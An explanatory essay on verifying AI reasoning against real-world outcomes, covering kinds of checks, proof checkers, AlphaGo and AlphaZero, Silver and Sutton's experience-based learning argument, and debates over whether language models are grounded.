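# Checking AI reasoning against real-world outcomes, and whether that could take it past human reasoning

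## What it means to check reasoning against an outcome

Checking AI reasoning against outcomes means judging an AI system's claims and actions by what happens afterward. The check might be whether a program runs, whether a forecast event occurs, or whether a chemical reaction gives the predicted amount of product. Developers use such checks to measure how good a system is and, increasingly, to train it. Some researchers expect this training to take AI past human reasoning, while others doubt that current language models have any real connection to the truth. Both positions depend on how much a check can establish, which varies greatly between kinds of check.

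### Language models, chains of thought and rewards

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Developers train it on a vast body of mostly human writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that really did come next becomes more probable. The product of this stage is a base model. To write, the program draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage z, made of tokens z₁ to z_T, after a prompt x is therefore a product, which *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses as its definition of a reasoning path:

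π(z | x) = π(z₁ | x) × π(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × π(z_T | x, z₁, …, z_T−1)

The formula has no term for truth, so a sentence gets a high probability if it fits the patterns in the training text, whether or not it is true.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) treats it as a finite sequence of steps, so that a checker can judge each step as well as the result. Its standard of correctness is an oracle, such as a human expert, that answers yes or no about every step.

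Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model makes an attempt, something gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely. The reward can arrive late. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Bista (2026), treats delayed consequences as central to the subject, since a move that looks good now may lose the game forty moves later. The setup is simpler for a model answering single questions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe the goal of training as raising the average reward, R(q, a), where q is a question and a is the model's attempt. The reward can be a person's rating, the result of running a program, or the model's own confidence, and the optimisation can proceed in much the same way with any of them.

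### Verification and grounding

A verifier is anything that judges whether an output is correct. *Rethinking Verifiability*, an undated blog post, uses the word equally broadly, for programs, people and trained models. An output is verified if it passes the verifier's test, even if the test is a poor guide to the world. Grounding, by contrast, means tying a system's claims or rewards to something that does not depend on what people or models believe, such as a measurement or an event.

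It is easy to verify answers without grounding the check in a real-world outcome. Yang and colleagues describe a training method in which a model answers the same question many times, and a program takes the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it. The program counts exactly, but it compares the model's answers only with each other, so if the most common answer is wrong, it still gets the full reward.

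An AI agent can also act in a real environment without getting a verdict on its work. When it works in somebody's files and applications, it makes real changes and can observe them. But *Echo* (2026) points out that this kind of open-ended work has no automatic oracle, meaning no signal of whether a change served the task.

A model can use tools without having its reasoning checked against an outcome, though the two are often confused. In ReTool and ToRL, two systems that Yang and colleagues discuss, the model ran Python code in the middle of its reasoning. Running the code gave the model new information, but the main reward came from matching a stored final answer. Another system, SWE-RL, learned to repair software from a reward for similarity to a stored repair, although a software repair can be tested by running the program.

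Researchers also disagree about what counts as grounding. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, contrast grounded rewards, which they define as signals from the environment itself, with "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. On their account, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was good supplies a grounded reward, because the report describes a consequence. An expert's approval of the recipe would not count. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) uses the term more broadly and gives training on people's preferences between responses as an example. The narrower sense is more useful for asking whether AI could go beyond human opinion, because the broader one already includes human opinion as a form of grounding.

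A check should also be independent of the system it tests. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that a check deserves trust only if its errors have a different source from the system's errors. Execution results and physical measurements meet this standard. A second language model is external to the first, but it learned from similar text in a similar way, so Yin trusts its answer no more than the first model's assessment of itself. This standard is probably too strict, since models from different developers do not share every mistake. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) relies on those differences by having two extra judge models from other families re-mark some of the outputs, in case the first judge had a systematic bias. Such a second opinion is useful, though less so than a physical measurement.

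### Kinds of check, and one claim put through them

The table sorts checks by what stands behind the verdict.

| Kind of check | What stands behind the verdict | How a wrong output can pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgment | Its confidence, or agreement among its repeated answers | The same mistake recurs each time |
| A learned judge | A model trained or prompted to score another model's output | Judge and author share a misconception, or the output has the style the judge favours |
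| A human expert | One person's knowledge and experience | Experts in general hold the same wrong view |
| An answer key | An answer that somebody worked out earlier | The key is wrong, or bad reasoning lands on the right answer |
| A program run | What the code does on the chosen tests | No test covers the faulty case |
| A proof checker | The rules of a formal logic | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
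| A simulator | The equations and settings its builders chose | The simulator leaves out an effect that matters |
| A measurement | An instrument reading | The instrument is off, or reads some other quantity |
| An event | Something that happens in the world | A bad forecast comes true by luck |

In practice, a single paper may combine several kinds of check. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* used exact string matching for one set of questions, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions for another, test cases for code, and a judge model for trivia and medicine. The judge model was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the wording agreed, so its verdicts depended mostly on an answer key.

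Suppose a language model proposes a new catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction, and predicts that it will double the yield from 40% to 80%. The yield is the share of the theoretically possible product that a chemist obtains.

When a model predicts the result of a chemical reaction that nobody has run, it can reread its argument and approve it, repeat the same answer fifty times, or get a high score from a model trained to grade reasoning. None of these checks adds evidence about what would happen in the flask. A chemist who has run similar reactions is a better check, because real measurements shaped the chemist's expectations, but the chemist is still predicting the result rather than measuring it.

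An answer key doesn't help with a really new catalyst, because nobody has recorded an answer for it. This is a general weakness of answer keys. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls them privileged information and observes that, without a key, checking an answer to a competition problem is about as hard as solving it.

Running a script can confirm that it reads 40 and 80 from a data file and correctly reports a doubling, but not that the numbers came from a laboratory. A simulator goes further by computing what should happen on the catalyst's surface. Silver and Sutton count readings from a materials simulator among grounded signals, which seems partly right. Although the simulator's output does not depend on anyone's opinion of this catalyst, it reflects what its builders believed about chemistry. How well grounded it is depends on how carefully somebody has compared it with experiments.

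The next check is an experiment. Chemists run the reaction several times with the old catalyst and several times with the new one, under the same conditions, and weigh the purified product. This is the first check on the list whose result could surprise everybody. It can still mislead, because leftover solvent adds weight and because a catalyst speeds a reaction up without changing the balance point at which it settles. A new catalyst that doubles the yield after one hour may therefore give no more product than the old one by the next morning. The last check is the event itself, which here is whether a factory that switches catalysts gets twice the product from the same raw material. The model's self-approval takes seconds, the laboratory work takes days and the factory trial may take months.

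Even a good measurement covers only what somebody chose to measure. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, a program can compute how far a robot's gripper is from an object using their positions, but determining whether a table is clean requires a different kind of evidence. Yin also distinguishes correctness from completeness. In one of Yin's test problems, the right answers were 0 and 2. The system gave only 2, which passed the check because substituting it into the problem worked. Re-encoding the problem so that software computes the full set of solutions reveals the missing answer. Yin argues that no such fix exists for claims about the open world. In the catalyst example, a hundred successful runs confirm those runs but cannot rule out a temperature at which the effect disappears.

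### Is a checked proof grounded?

A proof checker is software, such as Lean, that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives a small example, a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first gets a ≤ c from the two assumptions, then uses the fact that anything no greater than c is no greater than c + 1. Lean turns these lines into one complete derivation, and a small trusted core called the kernel checks it. *Construction-Verification* (2026) states that acceptance guarantees the theorem, provided that the logic itself is consistent.

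So a checked proof is verified about as firmly as anything can be. Whether it is grounded depends on the claim. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, supply a case very close to the catalyst. They proved in Lean the Langmuir model of adsorption, which describes how gas molecules settle on a surface. Molecules attach at a rate k₁pS, where p is the pressure and S the number of free sites, and leave at a rate k₂A, where A is the number of occupied sites. At equilibrium the two rates are equal. Writing K for k₁/k₂, the occupied share of all sites comes out as

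θ = Kp / (1 + Kp)

If the new catalyst raises Kp from 1/3 to 1, then θ, the fraction of occupied sites, rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Assuming product forms in proportion to the occupied sites, the reaction then runs twice as fast. Lean would accept a correct proof of this even if no chemist had tested the catalyst.

Bobbin and colleagues say that their verification "does not extend to the external world". When one of them described the team's proof of a related model, BET theory, to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate". Both were right, because the proof showed that the theory follows from its assumptions, while the experimentalist meant that it doesn't match measurements well.

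Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement matches what the scientist meant, and whether its assumptions fit the system under study. A proof checker settles only the first. In the catalyst example, the statement doesn't match what the scientist meant, because the theorem concerns speed and the claim concerned yield. It is also doubtful that the assumptions fit the system, since the Langmuir model treats all sites on the surface as equivalent.

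The proof is still useful. Krippendorf and colleagues report that formal work exposed a gap in a stability condition from a widely cited 2006 physics paper. Formal proof also requires assumptions to be stated, which leaves a record of them. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) calls everything one must believe in order to believe a result its trusted base, and Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem. An experimenter can use this list to see what still needs testing.

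In pure mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker's verdict is grounded in the relevant sense, because the claim is only that a conclusion follows from certain axioms. People choose the axioms, but their opinions do not alter what follows from them. Yang and colleagues accordingly group proof checking with program runs and game results. They caution that a checker can accept a proof even if the formal statement does not match the theorem as people express it in words, and that a checker that runs out of time has not refuted anything.

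### Three senses of exceeding human reasoning

"Past human reasoning" can mean at least three things. A system may beat the best individuals at a task, find results that no human had found, or use methods of thought that no human uses. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but has not discovered anything.

A discovery can rest on familiar methods. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for a fixed ε above zero. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues,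 2026). The explicit ε in their version is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to disprove the conjecture. The result was new, and most experts had probably believed the opposite. Yet Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier mathematicians. One ingredient they describe as novel is the use of increasingly complex number systems, where previous work had used a fixed one. The disproof is clear evidence that the model found a result no human had found, but only weak evidence that it thought in an unfamiliar way.

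Silver and Sutton say that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea that AI proves theorems differently from people. They had three models write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and recorded which earlier results each proof cited. On a scale where 1 means identical lists of citations, the average overlap was about 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and about 0.37 between those runs and the classical text. Definitions and basic postulates made up roughly 40% of citations in the AI proofs, compared with 13% in the human text.

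That is a measurable style, but not a new method of thought. About two thirds of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's argument and differed only in how much detail they cited, often by naming postulates that the classical text leaves unstated. The number of proofs with a different argument ranged from 34 of the 465 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 161 for GPT-6 Astra, so there is hardly a single AI way of proving things. The human side of the comparison was also just one book, and another geometer might have scored well below 1 against it too.

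People might find it hard to recognise a method that was truly foreign to them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that people will be able to verify AI results before they can understand them. A proof checker could then certify that a theorem is new and correct while mathematicians still could not tell whether the proof used an alien idea or just a very long chain of ordinary ones.

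## The argument that learning from outcomes can take AI past human reasoning

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that AI will become superhuman by learning mainly from the results of its own actions. Both have long worked on reinforcement learning. Silver helped build the game-playing systems of the AI company DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. They do not set the argument out in steps, but it needs four premises:

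1. A system that imitates people, or that people score before seeing the results, can learn only up to a limit.
2. Outcomes carry information that those human judgments lack.
3. A system that acts, observes and learns can extract that information.
4. Enough important questions yield usable outcomes.

If all four hold, AI can go past human reasoning on the questions that yield usable outcomes. If only games and software yield such outcomes, the conclusion applies only to those areas.

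Silver and Sutton also wrote in 2025 that developers had used up most high-quality human data, or soon would, and needed a source of data that improves as the system does. The argument for learning from outcomes doesn't depend on this shortage, because even an endless supply of human text would contain only what people think.

### What an experiential agent would do

Silver and Sutton describe agents that would differ from chatbots in four ways:

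- **Streams.** The agent learns over months or years, where a chatbot typically carries little from one conversation to the next.
- **Actions and observations.** It works through sensors, software and laboratory equipment as well as through dialogue.
- **Rewards.** Its rewards come from measured consequences.
- **Planning and reasoning.** It plans by predicting those consequences, and may come to reason in some form other than human language.

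Their health example combines all four. An assistant connected to a person's wearable devices tracks sleep, activity and diet over many months. Before it recommends a local gym or a health podcast, it uses a world model (a learned model that predicts what the environment will do next) to estimate how the recommendation would change the person's heart rate and sleep. It then compares the prediction with the devices' readings and corrects the model. Because the agent's goal is long-term success, it can learn to recommend something that has no effect in the first week.

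In science, an agent looking for a stronger material could get its reward from a simulator's calculation of tensile strength, the pull a material withstands before it breaks. An agent working against global warming could get its reward from measurements of carbon dioxide. That reward would be grounded in the real world, but it could be almost useless for learning. One project would barely change the global level, and many other causes also affect it, so the agent could hardly tell whether its own actions had helped.

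A single measurement also makes a poor goal, since nobody who wants to get fitter wants the lowest possible heart rate. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network compute the reward from the agent's dealings with both the user and the environment. For fitness, a simple version might be

reward = a × (fall in resting heart rate) + b × (extra sleep) + c × (extra steps)

where the network sets the weights a, b and c. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network lowers c. The agent pursues the measurements, while the user's satisfaction gradually changes which measurements count. Silver and Sutton think this would often allow people to correct a bad goal before it did serious harm, though they promise no guarantee.

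The scheme reintroduces human judgment, but only after the user has felt the consequences. Judgment at that point is better than an expert's approval in advance, but users can report only what they notice. For example, someone may feel excellent for years on a diet that is slowly damaging their arteries.

### The precedent of Go and chess

To build AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, DeepMind trained one neural network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it by reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict who would win. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

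Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop. A network that starts with random settings takes a board position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds and gives better move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

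(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The first part penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the sum penalises move probabilities that differ from what the search found. A better network makes the next search better, and the loop repeats. Without z, the program could simply have grown more confident in its own opinions.

After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The score overstates self-play's contribution because the new program also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added roughly 600 Elo points, on a scale where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

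In a fairer test, Silver and colleagues trained two copies of the same network, one on human games and the other by self-play. The copy trained on human games was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught copy played better and was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Starting from human data did not limit the programs to human level, however. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human games and hand-built features, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat Master 89–11. Human data may therefore have weakened Master, although the hand-built features could also explain part of the gap. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the self-taught program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That was already true of Master in the sense that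 matters here, since it had surpassed human play. Master's result is encouraging for language models, which also start from human data.

Human players already knew much of what AlphaGo Zero learned. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, though it later played previously unknown variations more often. It was late to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human players learn early. AlphaZero, a more general program, learned chess as well as Go without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its network.

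Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They represented a concept as a vector, a list of numbers c, that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it considered and rejected. Writing h⁺ and h⁻ for the network's internal activity along a chosen and a rejected line, they searched for the c with the smallest total of absolute values such that

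c · h⁺ ≥ c · h⁻ at every step of the line.

This favours vectors that are mostly zeros, so it picks out a few features that distinguish the better plan. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero largely lacked but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in grandmasters' games accounted for them too well.

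Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles that used the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

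The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may therefore reflect a general readiness to look for strange moves. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with a much stronger player. The study did not measure whether they won more games.

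One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. A grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first put it somewhere else, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but strong players had not combined them like this. Self-play had apparently produced chess knowledge that the world's best players lacked, though they could learn at least some of it from a few examples.

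### Does imitation impose a limit?

Silver and Sutton support their claim about imitation with a thought experiment. Suppose someone had trained an agent 5,000 years ago on the reasoning and expert answers of the time. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things. An agent trained 1,000 years ago might have explained it in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. In each period, experts would have marked the agent's answer correct and a better answer wrong. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent without grounding becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

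Yet a system trained only to imitate people can outperform all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks like those used in language models on written records of online chess games between players below a rating limit. The networks were trained to predict the next character of each record, with no reward for winning. Those trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, but the one trained with a limit of 1500 did not exceed it.

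The explanation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choice. An ideal imitator at a temperature of 1 makes each move as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, such an imitator can't outperform the best of those players, because its average score is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the model always makes the most popular move, which amounts to a vote among the players.

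Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the rest split evenly among four different blunders. A faithful copy of these players finds the best move 40% of the time, and a low-temperature copy finds it every time. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, the low-temperature copy makes it every time. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote, which removes errors that vary from person to person and entrenches the ones that most people share. For example, a low-temperature copy of people in an ancient animist society would have been more consistently animist than any of them.

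This fits the failure at 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like an erratic 1500 player, but that a 1500 player does not play like an erratic 2000 player. They also found less variety in the stronger group's moves, so voting can correct less. They caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

An imitator can also outperform all its teachers if each is good at different problems, as Zhang and colleagues prove. Similarly, a language model that has learned from doctors, lawyers and engineers can be competent in more fields than any one of them.

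So the first premise is too strong if it means that imitators can't outperform individuals. It is much more plausible if it means that they can't exceed the pooled knowledge of everyone they learned from. Even that limit is not quite exact, since known facts can imply things that nobody has noticed, and a system might reach a new result by combining them. But it would still have to tell sound combinations from unsound ones, and if it does that with a proof checker or by running a program, it is already learning from more than human opinion.

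Scoring by human judges sets a different limit, because people can recognise good ideas that they would never have had. The grandmasters in the chess study called some of AlphaZero's ideas "clever", though it helped that they had seen the continuations AlphaZero had worked out. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. If AlphaGo had been rewarded according to what professionals thought of each move at the time, training might well have discouraged that one. Silver and Sutton are right that human judges can miss ideas whose value becomes apparent only later, but the "impenetrable ceiling" they describe is probably some way above what the judges can do themselves.

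### What outcomes add

Outcomes can provide information that human judgments lack, such as the yield of an untried catalyst. It is harder to determine how much an AI can learn from an outcome.

A win or a loss in Go carries at most one bit of information, so the results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would fit into about 0.6 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. The program could learn so much from this little information because it had the exact rules and could search ahead, which gave it a detailed target for every move. In a sense, the rules already determined which moves were good, and the program worked out consequences of the rules that people had missed.

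Medicine has no rulebook like Go's, so a medical outcome has to supply a fact about the body that nobody could have computed from existing knowledge. Medical outcomes are therefore more valuable than Go results, but for the same reason, success in Go is a weak guide to how quickly a medical agent would learn.

The world model in Silver and Sutton's proposal partly addresses this problem. An agent that predicts a night of heart-rate readings can learn from every reading, including the many that have no effect on its reward.

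The history of science poses another difficulty for Silver and Sutton's claim that people moved beyond each older way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments, observing the results and updating their principles. It is hard to name an experiment that moved anyone from animism to theism. Even in physics, the outcomes were sometimes available long before anyone could use them. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers searched for an unseen planet, which was sensible under Newton's theory. Better measurements of the orbit would not have been enough to show them that space and time are curved. Albert Einstein developed that concept largely by thinking about problems in existing physics, and in 1915 he showed that it accounted for the shift.

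Physicists still needed experiments to distinguish Einstein's theory from one that was elegant but wrong. And a system that learns from outcomes may be able to form concepts as well as test them. AlphaZero formed chess concepts that no one had given it. But its designers had given it the board, the pieces and the aim of the game, and its concepts only had to describe positions on that board. Einstein changed the basic terms that physicists use to describe everything else. The game results don't show whether training on outcomes can produce that kind of change.

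Another objection is that people learn a lot from language without any reward. A child can read that the Earth goes round the Sun and know it from then on. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post replying to Silver and Sutton, raises a similar objection in its title, although its author agrees that systems should learn from continuing experience.

One reply is that somebody had to discover that the Earth goes round the Sun before anyone could write it down. Language spreads discoveries very easily, but they often begin with an observation. Silver and Sutton also expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of independent learning, and note that AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs. The objection makes a persuasive case that testimony speeds up learning, since an agent that refused all of it would have to repeat centuries of work before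 it reached anything new. But it does little to show that testimony alone would take the agent further than the people it learned from. The argument for learning from outcomes doesn't depend on Sutton's harsher view that language models have no ground truth at all.

### The remaining premises and Ineffable Intelligence

The other two premises, that a system can extract the information in outcomes and that enough important questions yield usable outcomes, are empirical. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems in the world. Their long list of possible rewards, which includes crop yields, exam results, profit and "likes", shows that signals are plentiful, but not that they are good guides to what people want. The number of likes a post gets is also little evidence of whether it is true. Evidence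 on both premises has to come from fields such as theorem proving, software, forecasting and laboratory science.

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a commercial bet on this argument. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history. Four of its six new cofounders came from Google DeepMind, and three of those worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

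Ineffable aims to build what it calls a superlearner. In Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company describes this as a system that "discovers all knowledge from its own experience", starting with elementary motor skills. Huang and Lin, writing for the investor Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, add that there will be no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from human text.

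This plan is bolder than the argument requires. AlphaGo Master surpassed human play after first learning from human games, so a system can pass human reasoning without discarding what people have written. Starting from nothing took AlphaGo Zero only a few days of computing, because a computer can play millions of games of Go in that time, but a superlearner discovering physics or medicine for itself would have to wait for experiments.

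## The argument that language models have no ground truth

Sutton's criticism of language models goes further than his essay with Silver. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), a September interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models have no ground truth, meaning nothing that settles whether an answer is right. If so, a model trained by imitation has no beliefs that an outcome could confirm or refute, so later experience has nothing to build on.

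### Sutton's case

Sutton began with goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings the most reward. A language model learns to continue text as a person would, and most prompts have many plausible continuations. Sutton argues that without a goal, none of them is the right one. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton replied that it doesn't count, because the prediction doesn't influence which tokens arrive.

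For the same reason, Sutton denied that imitation gives a model a useful prior for experience to improve. A prior is a first guess about the truth, and he thinks language models have no ground truth to guess at.

Sutton also distinguished predicting what people would say from predicting what would happen. A model that has read thousands of ships' logs can write what a captain would say about an approaching storm, but in Sutton's view it is only predicting the captain's words. A world model would predict what happens to the ship if it turns north.

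Finally, a learner should change when its prediction turns out to be wrong. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem often starts again when its approach is failing. Sutton answered that language models "will not be surprised by what happens next". He seems to have meant that an unexpected event leaves no lasting change in them.

He made an exception for mathematics, accepting that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. Finding a proof resembles planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn what its actions lead to.

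Sutton restated the argument at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Jin (金, 2026) reports in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Sutton called current AI very useful but said its two core limits are that it lacks goals and rewards and that it has difficulty confirming facts for itself. Sutton added that training on human data can't generate new knowledge.

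The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes a narrower version of the argument. Sutton argues that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones, and that ordinary generative models produce variations but can't evaluate them. He counts AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery", because a proof checker or a program run evaluates what they produce. Claude Code is a language model equipped with tools, so this version applies only to models that work without any check.

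### Whether a model's words are about anything

Philosophers and linguists have an older worry that sounds similar. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains it with Harnad's own example of someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, and nothing connects them to the world.

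Harnad wanted symbols to have meaning for the system that uses them. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) points out that the words in a book don't meet this standard, because they have meaning for readers but not for the book. Harnad proposed tying symbols to the senses through representations of how objects look and of the features that distinguish one category from another.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the worry to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions, E, and the communicative intents, I, that people use them to evoke:

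M ⊆ E × I

An expression such as "Open the window!" conveys an intent, in this case the wish for an open window. A model that learns only by predicting text is trained on expressions without the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are related.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, then intercepts the messages and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. Then a bear attacks, and the castaway asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus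 to fail here, and when they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

This has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. They therefore changed the story so that the castaways never notice the switch, and asked whether the messages would still mean anything. That question is harder because no level of performance seems to answer it.

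Modern networks compute with vectors rather than symbols, but numbers that stand only for relations between words seem as cut off from the world as dictionary entries. This is the vector grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements |
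| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other speaker means by the word |
| Epistemic | A database of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Linking the word "dog" to an image, as Harnad proposed, doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a dog. So a camera or a robot body is not enough, and they think it isn't necessary either. A model needs a suitable causal history instead, which they believe some text-only models have, particularly after training on human feedback. Roughly, if people reward a model for true statements about Paris, the city itself has helped to shape the model's internal states.

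*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that the models' internal states can be about the world, and say they don't credit the models with any conception of truth.

### Meaning something and being corrected by it

Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia has a meaningful belief about Sydney, but may never correct it if nobody mentions Canberra. Correction can also happen without meaning, as when a simple program adjusts one number after every wrong weather forecast. Few people would say that the number means anything to the program.

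The octopus thought experiment and Sutton's argument therefore concern different defects. Bender and Koller warn against confusing communicative intent with ground truth, because speakers can be mistaken. If both castaways wrongly believed a red berry was safe, an octopus that understood everything they meant would believe it too.

Correction matters more than meaning for whether AI can go past human reasoning. If researchers used measured yields to correct a chemistry model until it designed better catalysts than any chemist could, the catalysts would work whether or not the model's words had meaning. Human feedback, the remedy that Coelho Mollo and Millière favour, may do more for meaning than for correction, because it passes on the errors of the people who give it.

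### What next-word prediction answers to

One reply to Sutton is that predicting text does have a ground truth, which is the next token. During training, the model assigns that token a probability p and incurs a penalty of −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.9 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. This penalty precisely measures surprise, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

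A language model's penalty depends on how well it predicts the text, which may be wrong. For example, the expected word after "lightning never strikes the same place" is "twice", although lightning strikes some tall buildings many times a year. A model that gives "twice" a high probability gets a low penalty, even though the completed sentence is false.

Text can also record events, so Sutton's division between people and events is less sharp than he suggests. If a ship's log lists the wind every hour, the noon entry depends mostly on the wind. To predict that entry well, a model has to learn something about weather as well as about captains. Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) similarly argues that language models have clearly developed a deep representation of the world, and that Sutton defines "world model" by how a system acquires one.

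Patel also describes imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each attempt is one token long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. This comparison goes too far, because in reinforcement learning the learner's action affects what it sees next, whereas the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

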